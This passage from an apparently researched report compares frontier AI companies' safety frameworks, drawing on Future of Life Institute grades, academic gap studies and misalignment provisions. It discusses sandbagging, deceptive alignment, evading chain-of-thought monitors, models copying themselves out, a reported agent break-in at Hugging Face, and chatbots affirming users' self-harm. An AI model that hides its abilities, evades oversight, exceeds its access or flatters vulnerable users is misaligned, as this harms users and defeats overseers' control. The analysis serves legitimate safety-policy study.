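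Scores have also moved within the newer system. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) published marks for five companies on an earlier, more finely divided version of the same criteria:

| Company | Risk identification, July 2025 | Risk identification in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 33% | 23% |
| Anthropic | 28% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 32% |
| Google DeepMind | 17% | 22% |
| xAI | 5% | 22% |

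Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks in between and gained marks for coverage. The paper names no other company that made changes while the assessment was under way, yet OpenAI overtook Meta. OpenAI's mark for coverage rose from 50% to 75%, and its mark for exclusions rose from 10% to 50%. Meta's marks for known risks rose slightly, so its ten-point fall must have come from risk modelling.

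The most likely cause is that the researchers reassessed the same documents. Whenever one company updated its framework, they rechecked the other companies' scores for consistency, and they had also merged some of the criteria. That was sensible, but a difference of five or ten points between companies may depend on how strictly the researchers applied the criteria.

The frameworks the researchers scored include Google DeepMind's version 3.0, xAI's from August 2025 and Anthropic's version 2.2 from May 2025. They did not use the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic issued in December 2025, because the older policy was more comprehensive. Version 2.2 received the highest overall score in the paper, but Anthropic has since replaced it.

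## The Future of Life Institute's expert grades

Unlike SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute grades companies' tests as well as their frameworks. Its AI Safety Index can therefore show when a company promises to guard against a danger but never tests for it, or tests for dangers its framework leaves out. But the institute's experts follow no fixed formula, so nobody outside the panel can work out how much any one gap lowered a company's grade.

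### How the institute makes the index

The Summer 2026 edition came out in July and grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Two of the domains, Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks, are relevant to which risks a company covers. The other four deal with present harms, plans for controlling future systems, governance, and openness.

The institute picked the companies mainly from the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a leaderboard of AI models, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. The index includes Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, although none of them has published a framework. It leaves out seven of the twelve companies that SaferAI scored, including Amazon and Microsoft.

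Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from companies' policies, research papers, press reports and system cards. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. xAI, which had answered the previous survey, did not reply. Nearly half the questions concern whistleblowing, so most of what the panel knows about risk coverage comes from public documents.

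The staff sorted this evidence into grading sheets for seven outside experts, among them the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Each expert graded only the domains in their own field, on a written scale from A to F. The institute set no weights within a domain, so one expert could treat breadth of testing as decisive while another gave the most weight to outside audits. The institute then averaged the experts' grades for each domain and averaged the six domain grades to get an overall grade. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

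Small differences in score can change a letter grade. A C+ is worth 2.3 points, and the institute appears to round down when it converts an average back into a letter. OpenAI's 2.28 is therefore a C in the score table, although the institute's text calls it a C+ elsewhere. Six months earlier, the institute's reviewers had given OpenAI 2.31, just 0.03 points higher, which earned a C+.

### What companies promised and what they tested

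The panel grades a company's tests under Risk Assessment and its written policy under Safety Frameworks. To grade the policies, the panel uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence but can ignore SaferAI's weights.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks | Overall grade | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | 2.01 |
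| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | 0.33 |

The grades in both columns reflect more than coverage. Only one of the six Risk Assessment indicators measures which dangerous abilities a company tested for. The others measure how hard the testers tried to draw those abilities out, whether the company ran experiments comparing people with and without the model's help, and how far it let outsiders test the model, check its results or earn rewards for finding flaws.

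Much of what kept the leading companies at a C+ falls under these other indicators. In this edition, no company ran an experiment of that kind on its flagship model, and almost none had a properly independent review of its tests. The panel also found that companies had done too little to examine the risks of using models internally. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that outside testers finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. A company could fix all of these problems without testing for any additional risks.

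Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no safety framework, yet each got a D- in the framework grades, one step below xAI, which has published one. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams and for signing a set of Chinese safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". The grades in the lower half of the column are therefore a poor guide to the quality of the documents.

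In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral argued that the index penalises open models, which businesses can download and fit with whatever safety controls they need. That is a reasonable point about safeguards after release but a weak excuse for not testing, since a developer cannot recall a model that others have already downloaded.

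### The panel's comments on coverage

The broadest criticism came from one panelist, who wrote that the companies' tests had an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and "no discussion of how risks are chosen". The Future of Life Institute presents the comment as applying even to the strongest companies. It would be less fair as a criticism of the frameworks, since OpenAI and Meta both publish the conditions a risk must meet before they will track it. But someone who reads only the test results will mostly find scores for domains the company had already chosen.

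The next table condenses the grading sheet for dangerous-capability tests and covers only the five companies that reported any. The sheet contains no relevant tests for the other four. It does include Z.ai's score on a public cyber benchmark, but the institute considers that benchmark unrelated to risk assessment.

| Risk | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) | xAI (Grok 4.1) |
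|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scheming and misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under loss of control | Honesty and flattery only |
| Manipulation | Yes | No | Yes | No | No separate test |

Two reviewers said OpenAI had the broadest risk coverage. This seems to conflict with the last row, which shows that Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested in all five areas and OpenAI in four. Perhaps the reviewers had in mind the number and variety of tests within each area, although more tests in an area do not increase the number of risks covered. For biological and chemical risks alone, OpenAI's entry lists nine kinds of evidence, including exams on laboratory troubleshooting, protein and DNA design tasks, outside evaluations and a reward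 programme for people who could break the model's safeguards.

The panel was also inconsistent about manipulation. The Future of Life Institute faults Meta for omitting manipulation tests but does not fault OpenAI, which has the same "Not Mentioned" entry in the institute's own sheet. As part of its cyber evaluation, Meta had at least tested its model's skill at social engineering, or tricking people into giving up information or access.

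Only two companies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested for manipulation. Anthropic tested its model on two simulated campaigns, one to suppress voting and one to deepen political division, and concluded that the model would still need a person to direct most of the steps. Google DeepMind ran a study with human participants, in which Gemini changed people's beliefs more effectively than a non-AI comparison did (odds ratio up to 3.6). This effect was no higher than the previous model's and stayed below the company's early-warning level.

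xAI's tests had what one reviewer called "gaping holes", with no data on AI research as the main example. METR's comparison shows the same gap on paper, since xAI's framework does not name automated AI research either. Here the promise and the practice at least match.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 for cyber offence and manipulation, although its Responsible Scaling Policy sets no threshold for either. A separate document that it keeps for regulators does cover both. Anyone judging Anthropic by the policy alone would underestimate the range of risks it tests for.

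The mismatch is different for Meta, whose reviewers praised its "strong threat modeling" but considered its framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks. This may be because Meta's latest framework, from April 2026, gives numerical benchmark levels for some cyber risks but discloses no performance thresholds for chemical and biological risks, promising only "a combination of evaluations". Meta ran such evaluations on Muse Spark and decided that the model reached Meta's "high" risk level without safeguards. Outsiders can see that decision but cannot check it against a threshold that Meta had published beforehand.

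The grading sheet has no row for nuclear or radiological weapons, so a company that left them out of its framework would face no visible penalty. Only half of the frameworks in METR's comparison name these weapons. The institute's staff chose the rows, and the panel graded mainly from the information in the sheets. Some of the narrowness that the panelist complained about may therefore come from the institute's choice of rows as well as from the companies' frameworks.

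### Earlier editions

The institute has kept Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks as separate domains since the first edition of its grades in late 2024, when seven experts assessed six companies. According to United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*, the overall grades in that edition included a C for Anthropic, a D+ for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a D- for xAI.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported as a headline finding that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had reported substantive tests for abilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. One reviewer complained that the reasoning connecting a given test to a risk was "usually absent". According to the summary in the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), companies also showed a "striking lack of commitment" in many areas, above all on loss of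 control.

The winter edition in December 2025 covered eight companies. Its reviewers credited OpenAI with assessing "a wider set of risks" than its peers, and did so again in 2026. The Future of Life Institute advised xAI to cover more categories of risk in its framework, but xAI's framework was still the August 2025 version when the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026.

Companies' tests did cover more risks in the summer edition than in the winter one. According to the Future of Life Institute's winter evidence, Anthropic had run no chemical weapons tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but two chemistry experts later took part in testing Opus 4.7. Meta had said nothing about automated AI research or misalignment for Llama 4 and gave no methods for its weapons tests, but it reported on all of these in detail for Muse Spark. The institute also broadened its own coverage by giving manipulation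 a separate row for the first time.

The grades did not change accordingly. The table below gives each company's grades for summer 2025, winter 2025 and summer 2026, in that order. The winter grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+, B, C+ | C, C+, B- |
| OpenAI | C, B, C+ | C, C+, C+ |
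| Google DeepMind | C-, C+, C+ | D+, C+, C |
| Meta | D, D, D+ | D+, D+, C- |
| xAI | F, D, D- | D+, D+, D |

Anthropic's grade for testing fell from B to C+ just as its tests began to cover chemical weapons and manipulation. In its 2026 list of progress, the Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal use to its framework, but the company's framework grade fell from C+ to C. Anthropic's framework grade rose even though reviewers condemned the company for weakening its commitment to pause development.

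Other things changed at the same time. Two of the eight winter reviewers left and a new one joined, the companies released new models, and Anthropic, which had run experiments with human participants for Opus 4.6, did not repeat them for Opus 4.7. Any of these changes could move an average by a grade or so, so the written comments are better evidence of how coverage has changed than the letter grades.

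### Present harms and catastrophic risks

The panelist who found the definition of danger too narrow also called the companies' focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". These deaths have already happened, and families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who then died by suicide. Tegan Maharaj, a machine learning researcher on the panel, made a similar point in the Future of Life Institute's winter edition, listing suicides and psychosis among harms that people "are being told not to worry" about.

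Hardly any of this is severe enough to count as a risk under the frameworks' definitions. The Future of Life Institute sheets give the thresholds. Anthropic's document for regulators sets its threshold at more than fifty deaths from a single incident or a billion dollars of damage, and its Responsible Scaling Policy covers only more extreme events. xAI's threshold for catastrophic misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

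Defenders of such high thresholds usually argue that a framework is for rare catastrophes that a company must prepare for in advance, while usage rules, refusal training and product teams deal with everyday harm. The institute's own reasoning partly supports this argument. It says it is interested in dangerous-capability tests because market forces often suffice for routine risks, whereas "frontier threats require deliberate foresight". It also grades present harms in a separate domain, although its panelist objects to this kind of separation.

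A company can evidently train a model to refuse ordinary harmful requests without having a framework for catastrophic risks. Alibaba Cloud has no framework, yet its model had the best score of any company's on HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark that covers violence, fraud, harassment and similar content. It scored 0.98 out of 1, just ahead of OpenAI's 0.97.

But the defence also depends on the other policies working, and the panel doubted that they do. OpenAI got only a C for Current Harms despite its benchmark score, and reviewers pointed to the lawsuits over self-harm. One reviewer described suicide and psychosis as cases where training a model to please its user had arguably worked "too well". If so, better refusals may not help much, because the person in danger might never make a request that looks harmful.

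Counting harm by incident is also a problem because harm from a chatbot reaches people one at a time. A product could contribute to hundreds of deaths without any single event passing Anthropic's threshold of fifty. OpenAI's definition, as the institute quotes it, does not refer to single incidents, so it might in principle include harm added up across many users. However, OpenAI's list of tracked domains has no category for such harm.

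A framework can exclude a harm for reasons other than its size. The Future of Life Institute cites reports linking Anthropic's model to an American strike on a school in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know how the military had used the system, and said the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Anthropic's part in the strike is unclear. Still, the reported toll is more than twice the company's own figure for a large-scale harm, and neither of its documents lists military use by a lawful customer as a risk.

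Covering some risks outside the safety framework is defensible if a company's other rules for them are equally firm. For example, a model might have to pass a test for self-harm risks before release, with someone empowered to stop the release. The index does not show whether such rules exist. Its Current Harms domain covers benchmark scores, watermarks, privacy, military work and the handling of past incidents, and the institute accepts that this domain probably understates the true scale of harm.

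## Academic analyses of what the frameworks leave out

Academic researchers have used two main methods to look for gaps in the frameworks. Some compare a company's list of risks with a much longer catalogue of AI risks. Others compare how companies choose which risks to cover with the methods in established risk management standards. Researchers using either method find large gaps, but they can't easily tell whether a company deals with a missing risk under another policy.

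### The 2024 grading rubric

When only four companies had published frameworks, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed grading them from A to F. Their rubric spells out its seven criteria in 21 indicators, but only some of the criteria could expose a missing risk:

| Criterion | What the grader asks | Could it expose a missing risk? |
|---|---|---|
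| Credibility | Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Yes, if the grader thinks of the risk |
| Robustness | Would it still work if risks changed or a safeguard failed? | Yes, through stress tests against worst-case scenarios |
| Feasibility | Can the company do what it promises? | No |
| Compliance | Will staff follow the rules? | No |
| Empowerment | Do the people in charge have enough resources and independence? | No |
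| Transparency | Are the commitments clear, complete and explained? | Partly, by showing that the company gave no reasons for its choice |
| External scrutiny | Do outsiders review the framework and its use? | Partly, if they look for blind spots |

None of the indicators directly measures whether a framework's list of risks is complete. Credibility comes closest, because a framework that ignored biological weapons could not keep risk at an acceptable level, however well it dealt with cyber attacks, and so ought to get a poor grade. But the rubric contains no list of risks, so the grader would have to notice the omission without being prompted.

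Averaging could also hide a poor grade. Alaga and colleagues set no weights, and they warn that a framework with an F for both credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even with As for everything else. On their six-step scale, a simple average of those grades would fall between a B and a C. They also designed the rubric mainly for catastrophes, which they define as 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in costs. A company could probably leave out discrimination or self-harm and still get an A on every criterion.

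Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to use the rubric. The simplest is a survey, preferably of more than 20 independent experts. In a Delphi study, the experts would also see each other's anonymous reasons, discuss them in a workshop and then revise their grades. In an audit, the graders could read confidential documents and interview staff. If a framework leaves out a risk, only an audit could reliably establish whether the company handles it elsewhere.

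Nobody seems to have published grades that use the rubric as written. The closest equivalents are the Future of Life Institute's letter grades and the scores by Stelling and colleagues, who used the kind of risk list that the rubric lacks.

### OpenAI's framework and 24 kinds of risk

The most detailed comparison of a framework with a broad risk catalogue covers only OpenAI. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) matched each risk that OpenAI's April 2025 framework prioritised for evaluation to a subdomain of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The repository sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

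The researchers then judged how firmly OpenAI had committed itself, using terms from affordance theory, which usually describes how objects such as social media platforms shape what people do. A "demand" is an instruction that nobody can work around, a "request" is one that people can avoid, and "allow" means that people are free to act or not. The researchers applied these labels, and a few others, to passages about OpenAI's chief executive, its internal Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee.

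The table below adds up their results for each domain.

| MIT domain | Subdomains | Some evaluation requested | Only research requested | Evaluation merely allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Misinformation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Malicious actors | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
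| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **24** | **3** | **3** | **18** |

OpenAI requests evaluation in three of the 24 subdomains (12.5%) and demands it in none. Its coverage of those three is also incomplete. One of them combines cyber attacks with weapons and mass harm, but OpenAI asks for neither tests nor research on lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

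Coggins and colleagues found no demands in OpenAI's framework, partly because the chief executive or their delegate appoints the advisory group, controls the resources for testing and can make decisions without the group. The board can reverse those decisions but does not have to. This is a fair criticism of how OpenAI divides authority. But the researchers also argue that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard no voluntary policy could contain a demand, so finding none in OpenAI's framework does not show that OpenAI is less committed than its rivals.

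The figure of three in 24 also depends on some generous matching. One of the three subdomains is "governance failure", MIT's term for laws and oversight that fail to keep up with AI. OpenAI gets credit for it because its self-improvement category mentions progress too fast for the company's own oversight. The research column includes "competitive dynamics" because OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model. Coggins and colleagues themselves observe that this clause would make OpenAI more tolerant of danger. Without these two entries, the count would be two subdomains each for evaluation and research.

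A more serious problem is that the measure counts every subdomain equally, so a framework for severe harms was likely to score low. If OpenAI added tests for toxic content and for unequal performance between social groups, its share would rise from 12.5% to 21%, although it would be no better prepared for a catastrophe. Other subdomains, such as environmental harm and the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, are hard to assess by testing a model.

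*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) also draws on MIT data, but it compares the coverage of government documents with experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector is. A similar weighting for company frameworks could improve the comparison by separating important omissions from those that only lower the coverage percentage.

Coggins and colleagues also question how OpenAI treats the risks it does cover. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" capability levels, which it said had played no operational part in its work. The researchers interpret this as encouraging OpenAI to release models with a medium ability to cause severe harm, as it had already done with o1. The framework does not require extra safeguards in a tracked domain until a model reaches High, although calling this encouragement may be too strong.

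### Comparisons across several companies

Broader studies reach a similar conclusion in much less detail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, lists the risks in the same twelve frameworks that METR compared and finds that they concentrate on the usual domains. It cites unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without the subject's consent as examples of prominent risks that get less emphasis.

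Its list does not entirely match METR's. The report lists G42 as covering "autonomous operation and advanced manipulation", neither of which appears in METR's entry for the company. METR lists two companies as covering manipulation and the report lists three, so researchers can evidently disagree even about what a framework includes.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, uses only four risk categories. It finds that the policies of seven leading developers fully include information security but only partially include intentional misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and what it calls "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, AI-related psychosis and self-harm. "Partially" could mean anything from almost nothing to almost everything, and the seven companies share one rating in each category, so the ratings are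 not much use for comparing them.

METR's comparison does not list model theft among the threats, presumably because companies treat security as a safeguard and not as a risk domain. Someone who looked only at the list of domains would wrongly conclude that the frameworks ignore theft.

Unlike the other comparisons, *Frontier AI Auditing* also checks its categories against real events. Among the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, its four categories covered every one that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. This is good evidence that the categories fit the harms people are reporting now. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because the database includes only incidents that have already happened.

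The frameworks look even narrower when risks are classified by impact. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses five classes, only one of which is catastrophic and existential risk. It finds that current pressures are greatest in three of the others: misuse and crime, information integrity, and critical systems. The frameworks' cyber domains overlap with misuse and crime and with critical systems, but few frameworks address information integrity beyond manipulation.

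### How companies arrive at a short list

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards, including the general standard ISO 31000 and one for medical devices. Under ISO 31000, an organisation looks for sources of risk, possible events and the people they might affect, and takes account of what it does not know. The companies, however, mostly start with risks they have already chosen, although the standards contain no list of AI risks to copy.

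OpenAI and Microsoft call their assessments "holistic", but the researchers found no clear explanation of what that means in practice. Meta comes closer to the standards because it describes workshops with outside experts to look for emerging risks. The frameworks generally do not discuss the limits of the companies' knowledge, even though much of the evidence about these risks is uncertain.

This explains how a short list can persist, but it does not prove the list is wrong. A company could follow ISO 31000 and end up with the same list of risks as before. The standards also have weaknesses, since they are often abstract and were not written with frontier AI in mind.

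Several of the same researchers contributed to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), which examines the whole risk management process. They found that when identifying risks, many companies concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and pay less systematic attention to the tools it can use, who has access to it and where people deploy it. These factors matter because a mediocre model with access to a hospital's network could do more damage than a highly capable one confined to a chat window.

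This focus on capabilities affects which risks the frameworks cover. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that capability thresholds work poorly for risks that a model's performance does not reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights. Unlawful surveillance is probably a good example. A model does not need to be especially advanced to sort through people's messages, and whether this is an abuse depends largely on who does it and why. A company that looks for dangerous new abilities could easily overlook this risk.

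The paper lists five open problems in identifying risks. It classes one, the neglect of tools and deployment, as a failure of implementation, which means that companies could do better with existing knowledge. The other four are harder to blame on companies, because either the established methods do not fit frontier AI well or experts have not agreed on an answer. These include predicting unprecedented events and anticipating harms that appear only after other businesses have built a model into their products.

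*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also relays a warning that a catalogue can seem more complete than it is. This applies to the MIT comparison, since a framework could cover all 24 subdomains and still miss a danger that no researcher had written about.

These studies are not fully independent. SaferAI staff and Peter Slattery, the lead author of the MIT repository, helped write both papers on risk management. The studies' agreement with SaferAI's low marks for risk identification is therefore weaker support for those marks than it first appears.

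### When a missing risk is a neglected one

The usual defence, shared by the Frontier Model Forum, is that other policies cover the risks a framework omits. For some risks this is clearly true. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, hallucinations, disallowed content and several other problems outside the framework. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) found the same pattern more widely when they searched for keywords in the technical reports and system cards that seven American and Chinese developers published between 2022 and 2025. Discrimination and hate speech had been a concern from the start, and developers also widely discussed violent or sexual content and factual accuracy.

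The developers' documents largely left out deskilling (the loss of human abilities through over-reliance on AI) and addiction (an unhealthy attachment to AI). Both topics were almost as rare in research. Of roughly 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, only ten dealt with threats to cognition or mental health.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons, though they admit these rest heavily on their own perception. The harm builds up over many conversations, so it is harder to detect than a single toxic answer. Companies also have little commercial reason to encourage people to use their products less.

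A risk missing from both the framework and the technical documents is more likely to be neglected than one missing only from the framework. But a keyword search can understate a company's attention to a risk, because it can miss tests described in other words and does not cover internal product rules. It can also overstate that attention, because it counts any discussion of a risk, even if the company did nothing about it.

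Researchers also disagree about which harms a developer should be responsible for. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes addiction in its scope but leaves out deskilling, the gradual loss of skills, which it treats as a structural risk. The paper recommends that auditors concentrate on harms they can link directly to something a company did or failed to do. By that reasoning, a framework can reasonably omit deskilling, whereas Chalkidis and Søgaard consider the omission a serious oversight.

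Testing for a risk outside a framework does not fully address the criticism that the framework neglects it. OpenAI may measure bias in every model, but its framework gives no guidance on safeguards for risks outside its priority list.

An omission is hardest to justify when the harm clearly meets the company's own definition of severe. Lethal autonomous weapons could kill thousands of people, so OpenAI cannot exclude them as too small a harm. It might argue that its models add little to the danger or that its other rules already forbid such uses. Coggins and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's other policies, so their study cannot show whether the company has neglected the risk or addressed it elsewhere.

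Companies could clear up many of these cases by publishing a risk register. Such registers are common in other industries, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as lists of risks with their priorities, owners and mitigation plans. For each risk outside its framework, a developer could name the policy that applies and the person responsible, so readers could see which risks had no owner. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* recommends that a register also record how the company identified its risks and what it changed over time.

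## The missing misalignment and loss-of-control risks

Critics pointed to misalignment as a gap in May 2024, within a day of Google DeepMind publishing its first framework. The leading developers mostly agreed that a frontier framework should cover this risk, unlike deskilling or surveillance. They replied that other risks would come first, or that they could not yet define and measure this one. Most have since added provisions on misalignment or loss of control, so the debate is now about whether those provisions would change what a company does.

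### What the first frameworks contained

When METR first compared the companies' frameworks, in August 2024, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all covered autonomous replication. But critics complained that the companies treated autonomy as a capability and said little about whether a model might act against its developer's wishes.

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is the clearest example. Autonomy was one of its four risk domains, and a model reached the threshold if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. This is close to the classic picture of a runaway AI, but Google DeepMind defined the whole domain as a risk of misuse, and explained that such a model would be especially hard to contain if "well-equipped bad actors" supported it. It took the same view of automated AI research, considering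 a model that could triple the pace of algorithmic progress dangerous mainly because malicious people might use it to build powerful AI of their own.

Google DeepMind mentioned "misaligned AI" only in a list of future work, where it wrote that protecting against systems that act adversarially towards humans might require new evaluations and new controls.

On the day the framework was published, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch wrote in *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) that its safety practices for deployment were "kinda vague and only about misuse". A longer critique, *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (2024), followed a day later. In the comments, a Google DeepMind staff member pointed out that one of the framework's deployment levels did include protections for internal use. Stein-Perlman replied that these seemed to guard against employees misusing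 the model, whereas the greater worry was "AI scheming and escaping when the lab uses AIs internally", and the staff member conceded the point.

Other commenters made the same criticism of Google DeepMind's peers. One wrote that Anthropic's policy "focuses on misuse" and lacked the tests and safety practices for ASL-4, a higher tier of safeguards that Anthropic had named but not yet defined. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was fair. The same commenter gave OpenAI more credit for at least setting thresholds for risks beyond misuse, but thought they were too high. Stein-Perlman still preferred Anthropic's policy because Anthropic treated internal use like external release, while OpenAI had "almost no protections for internal deployment".

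One analyst gave credit for describing the dangerous model, and the other for protecting the company while it used that model. By their account, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had done both. A year later, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Stein-Perlman still complained about the "one extremely frustrating sentence on alignment" in OpenAI's original document.

### Why a misuse threshold can miss the danger

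A misuse threshold marks the abilities that would help an attacker. It works only if the test result reflects the model's real abilities and the harm requires an outside user.

For the test, OpenAI aims to use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, with the best available supporting software, so that the result comes close to what a determined attacker could extract. This corrects for refusals but not for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Equipment in older industries cannot deliberately hide its faults, and Stelling and colleagues list sandbagging among the reasons why AI needs a more proactive approach than those industries.

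A falsely low test result matters because every later step depends on it. Under the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the thresholds counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. Safety margins only partly solve this problem. In 2024, Google DeepMind planned to retest whenever a model's effective compute, a combined measure of its size, data, algorithms and computing power, had grown sixfold. It wanted its tests to give a warning at least that far ahead of a threshold. This margin protects against fast progress between tests, but a model that hid part of its ability would be closer to the threshold than its test results suggested.

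A misaligned model could also act months before release, while it is writing the company's code or running its experiments. Someone who wants to misuse a model usually has to wait for access, so companies put most of their misuse safeguards in place at release. Filters and account bans do little against a misaligned model before then. Security helps more, and Google DeepMind notes that the controls meant to stop outsiders from stealing a model also make it harder for the model to copy itself out of the company's systems.

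The break-in at Hugging Face is a real example of harm before release, since it happened during the test meant to measure the danger. OpenAI's agents could have done this without hidden aims, and a framework whose safeguards begin at external release would not have stopped them.

Running capability tests early can make them more trustworthy. A model can deliberately sandbag only if it can recognise a test and has some idea of how to fool the people running it. If a company tests for those abilities while they are still weak, it has better grounds for believing the results. Google DeepMind's later thresholds depend on this reasoning, and they would fail if the abilities arrived suddenly or the company tested too rarely to catch them.

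### The developers' reply

The Google DeepMind staff member explained that the team had begun with deliberate misuse because it "seemed more likely to us to appear first". OpenAI gave a different reason in April 2025, when it decided not to set formal thresholds for long-range autonomy and self-replication. It wrote that the threat models for these risks were "not yet sufficiently mature", though they justified more research. (Cohere also cites immature research, but it rejects autonomy risks altogether.)

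Expecting a risk to arrive later is a sensible reason to give it lower priority, but a weak reason to leave it out of a framework meant to prepare for risks in advance. Google DeepMind wanted its framework in place "well before these risks materialize". The Hugging Face break-in came about two years after the framework's first version. That gap may be consistent with misuse arriving first, but it left little time to develop a new kind of safeguard.

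The argument from immaturity is stronger, because even people who took misalignment seriously disagreed about what would be enough. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's critique, one person thought a company could use ASL-4 models at less than 5% risk by very carefully applying existing methods, mostly from "control", which tries to stop a model doing harm even if it is misaligned. The same person thought getting the risk below 1% would probably take something better. Another had yet to see a solid case that particular control techniques would work on such models, and wanted a firmer theoretical understanding first. A company can hardly write a precise rule while experts disagree this much. It could still write a rule for handling its own uncertainty, such as limiting the internal use of a model until an outside reviewer had examined the evidence.

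OpenAI's version of the argument also creates a problem with sandbagging. A risk must be measurable to become a Tracked Category, but sandbagging makes measurements unreliable, so it could stay under research for the same reason it is dangerous. OpenAI partly addresses this: if a model sandbags, OpenAI will look for a way to draw out its real ability, or else assume a cautious upper limit. This is a good rule, but it only works if OpenAI notices the sandbagging.

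### Google DeepMind's thresholds

Google DeepMind has changed its treatment of misalignment in every version of its framework:

| Version | Place of misalignment | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Future work | None | None |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Exploratory section on "deceptive alignment" | Instrumental Reasoning Levels 1 and 2 | Monitoring at Level 1, research at Level 2 |
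| 3.0, September 2025 | Exploratory section on misalignment, "illustrative only" | The same two levels | Possible monitoring at Level 1, research at Level 2 |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Joint domain with AI research | One level, for stealth and situational awareness | Periodic risk assessments, and approval before external and high-risk internal use |

The second version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), introduced the idea that later versions have kept. Google DeepMind defined deceptive alignment as the risk that AI systems "purposefully undermine human control", and declined to say how likely it was. It instead described when a model would become able to do this, which required both situational awareness, the ability to work out and use details of the setting it is running in, and stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight.

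A model reaches Level 1 when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind can no longer rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google DeepMind's response was an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. At Level 2, the model could undermine control even with this monitor in place, and Google DeepMind offered only research as a response.

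Google DeepMind removed the old autonomy domain at the same time, reasoning that the new section covered most of that domain's advanced risks. It judged that any misuse of autonomous models needed no extra safeguards at deployment and only fairly modest security.

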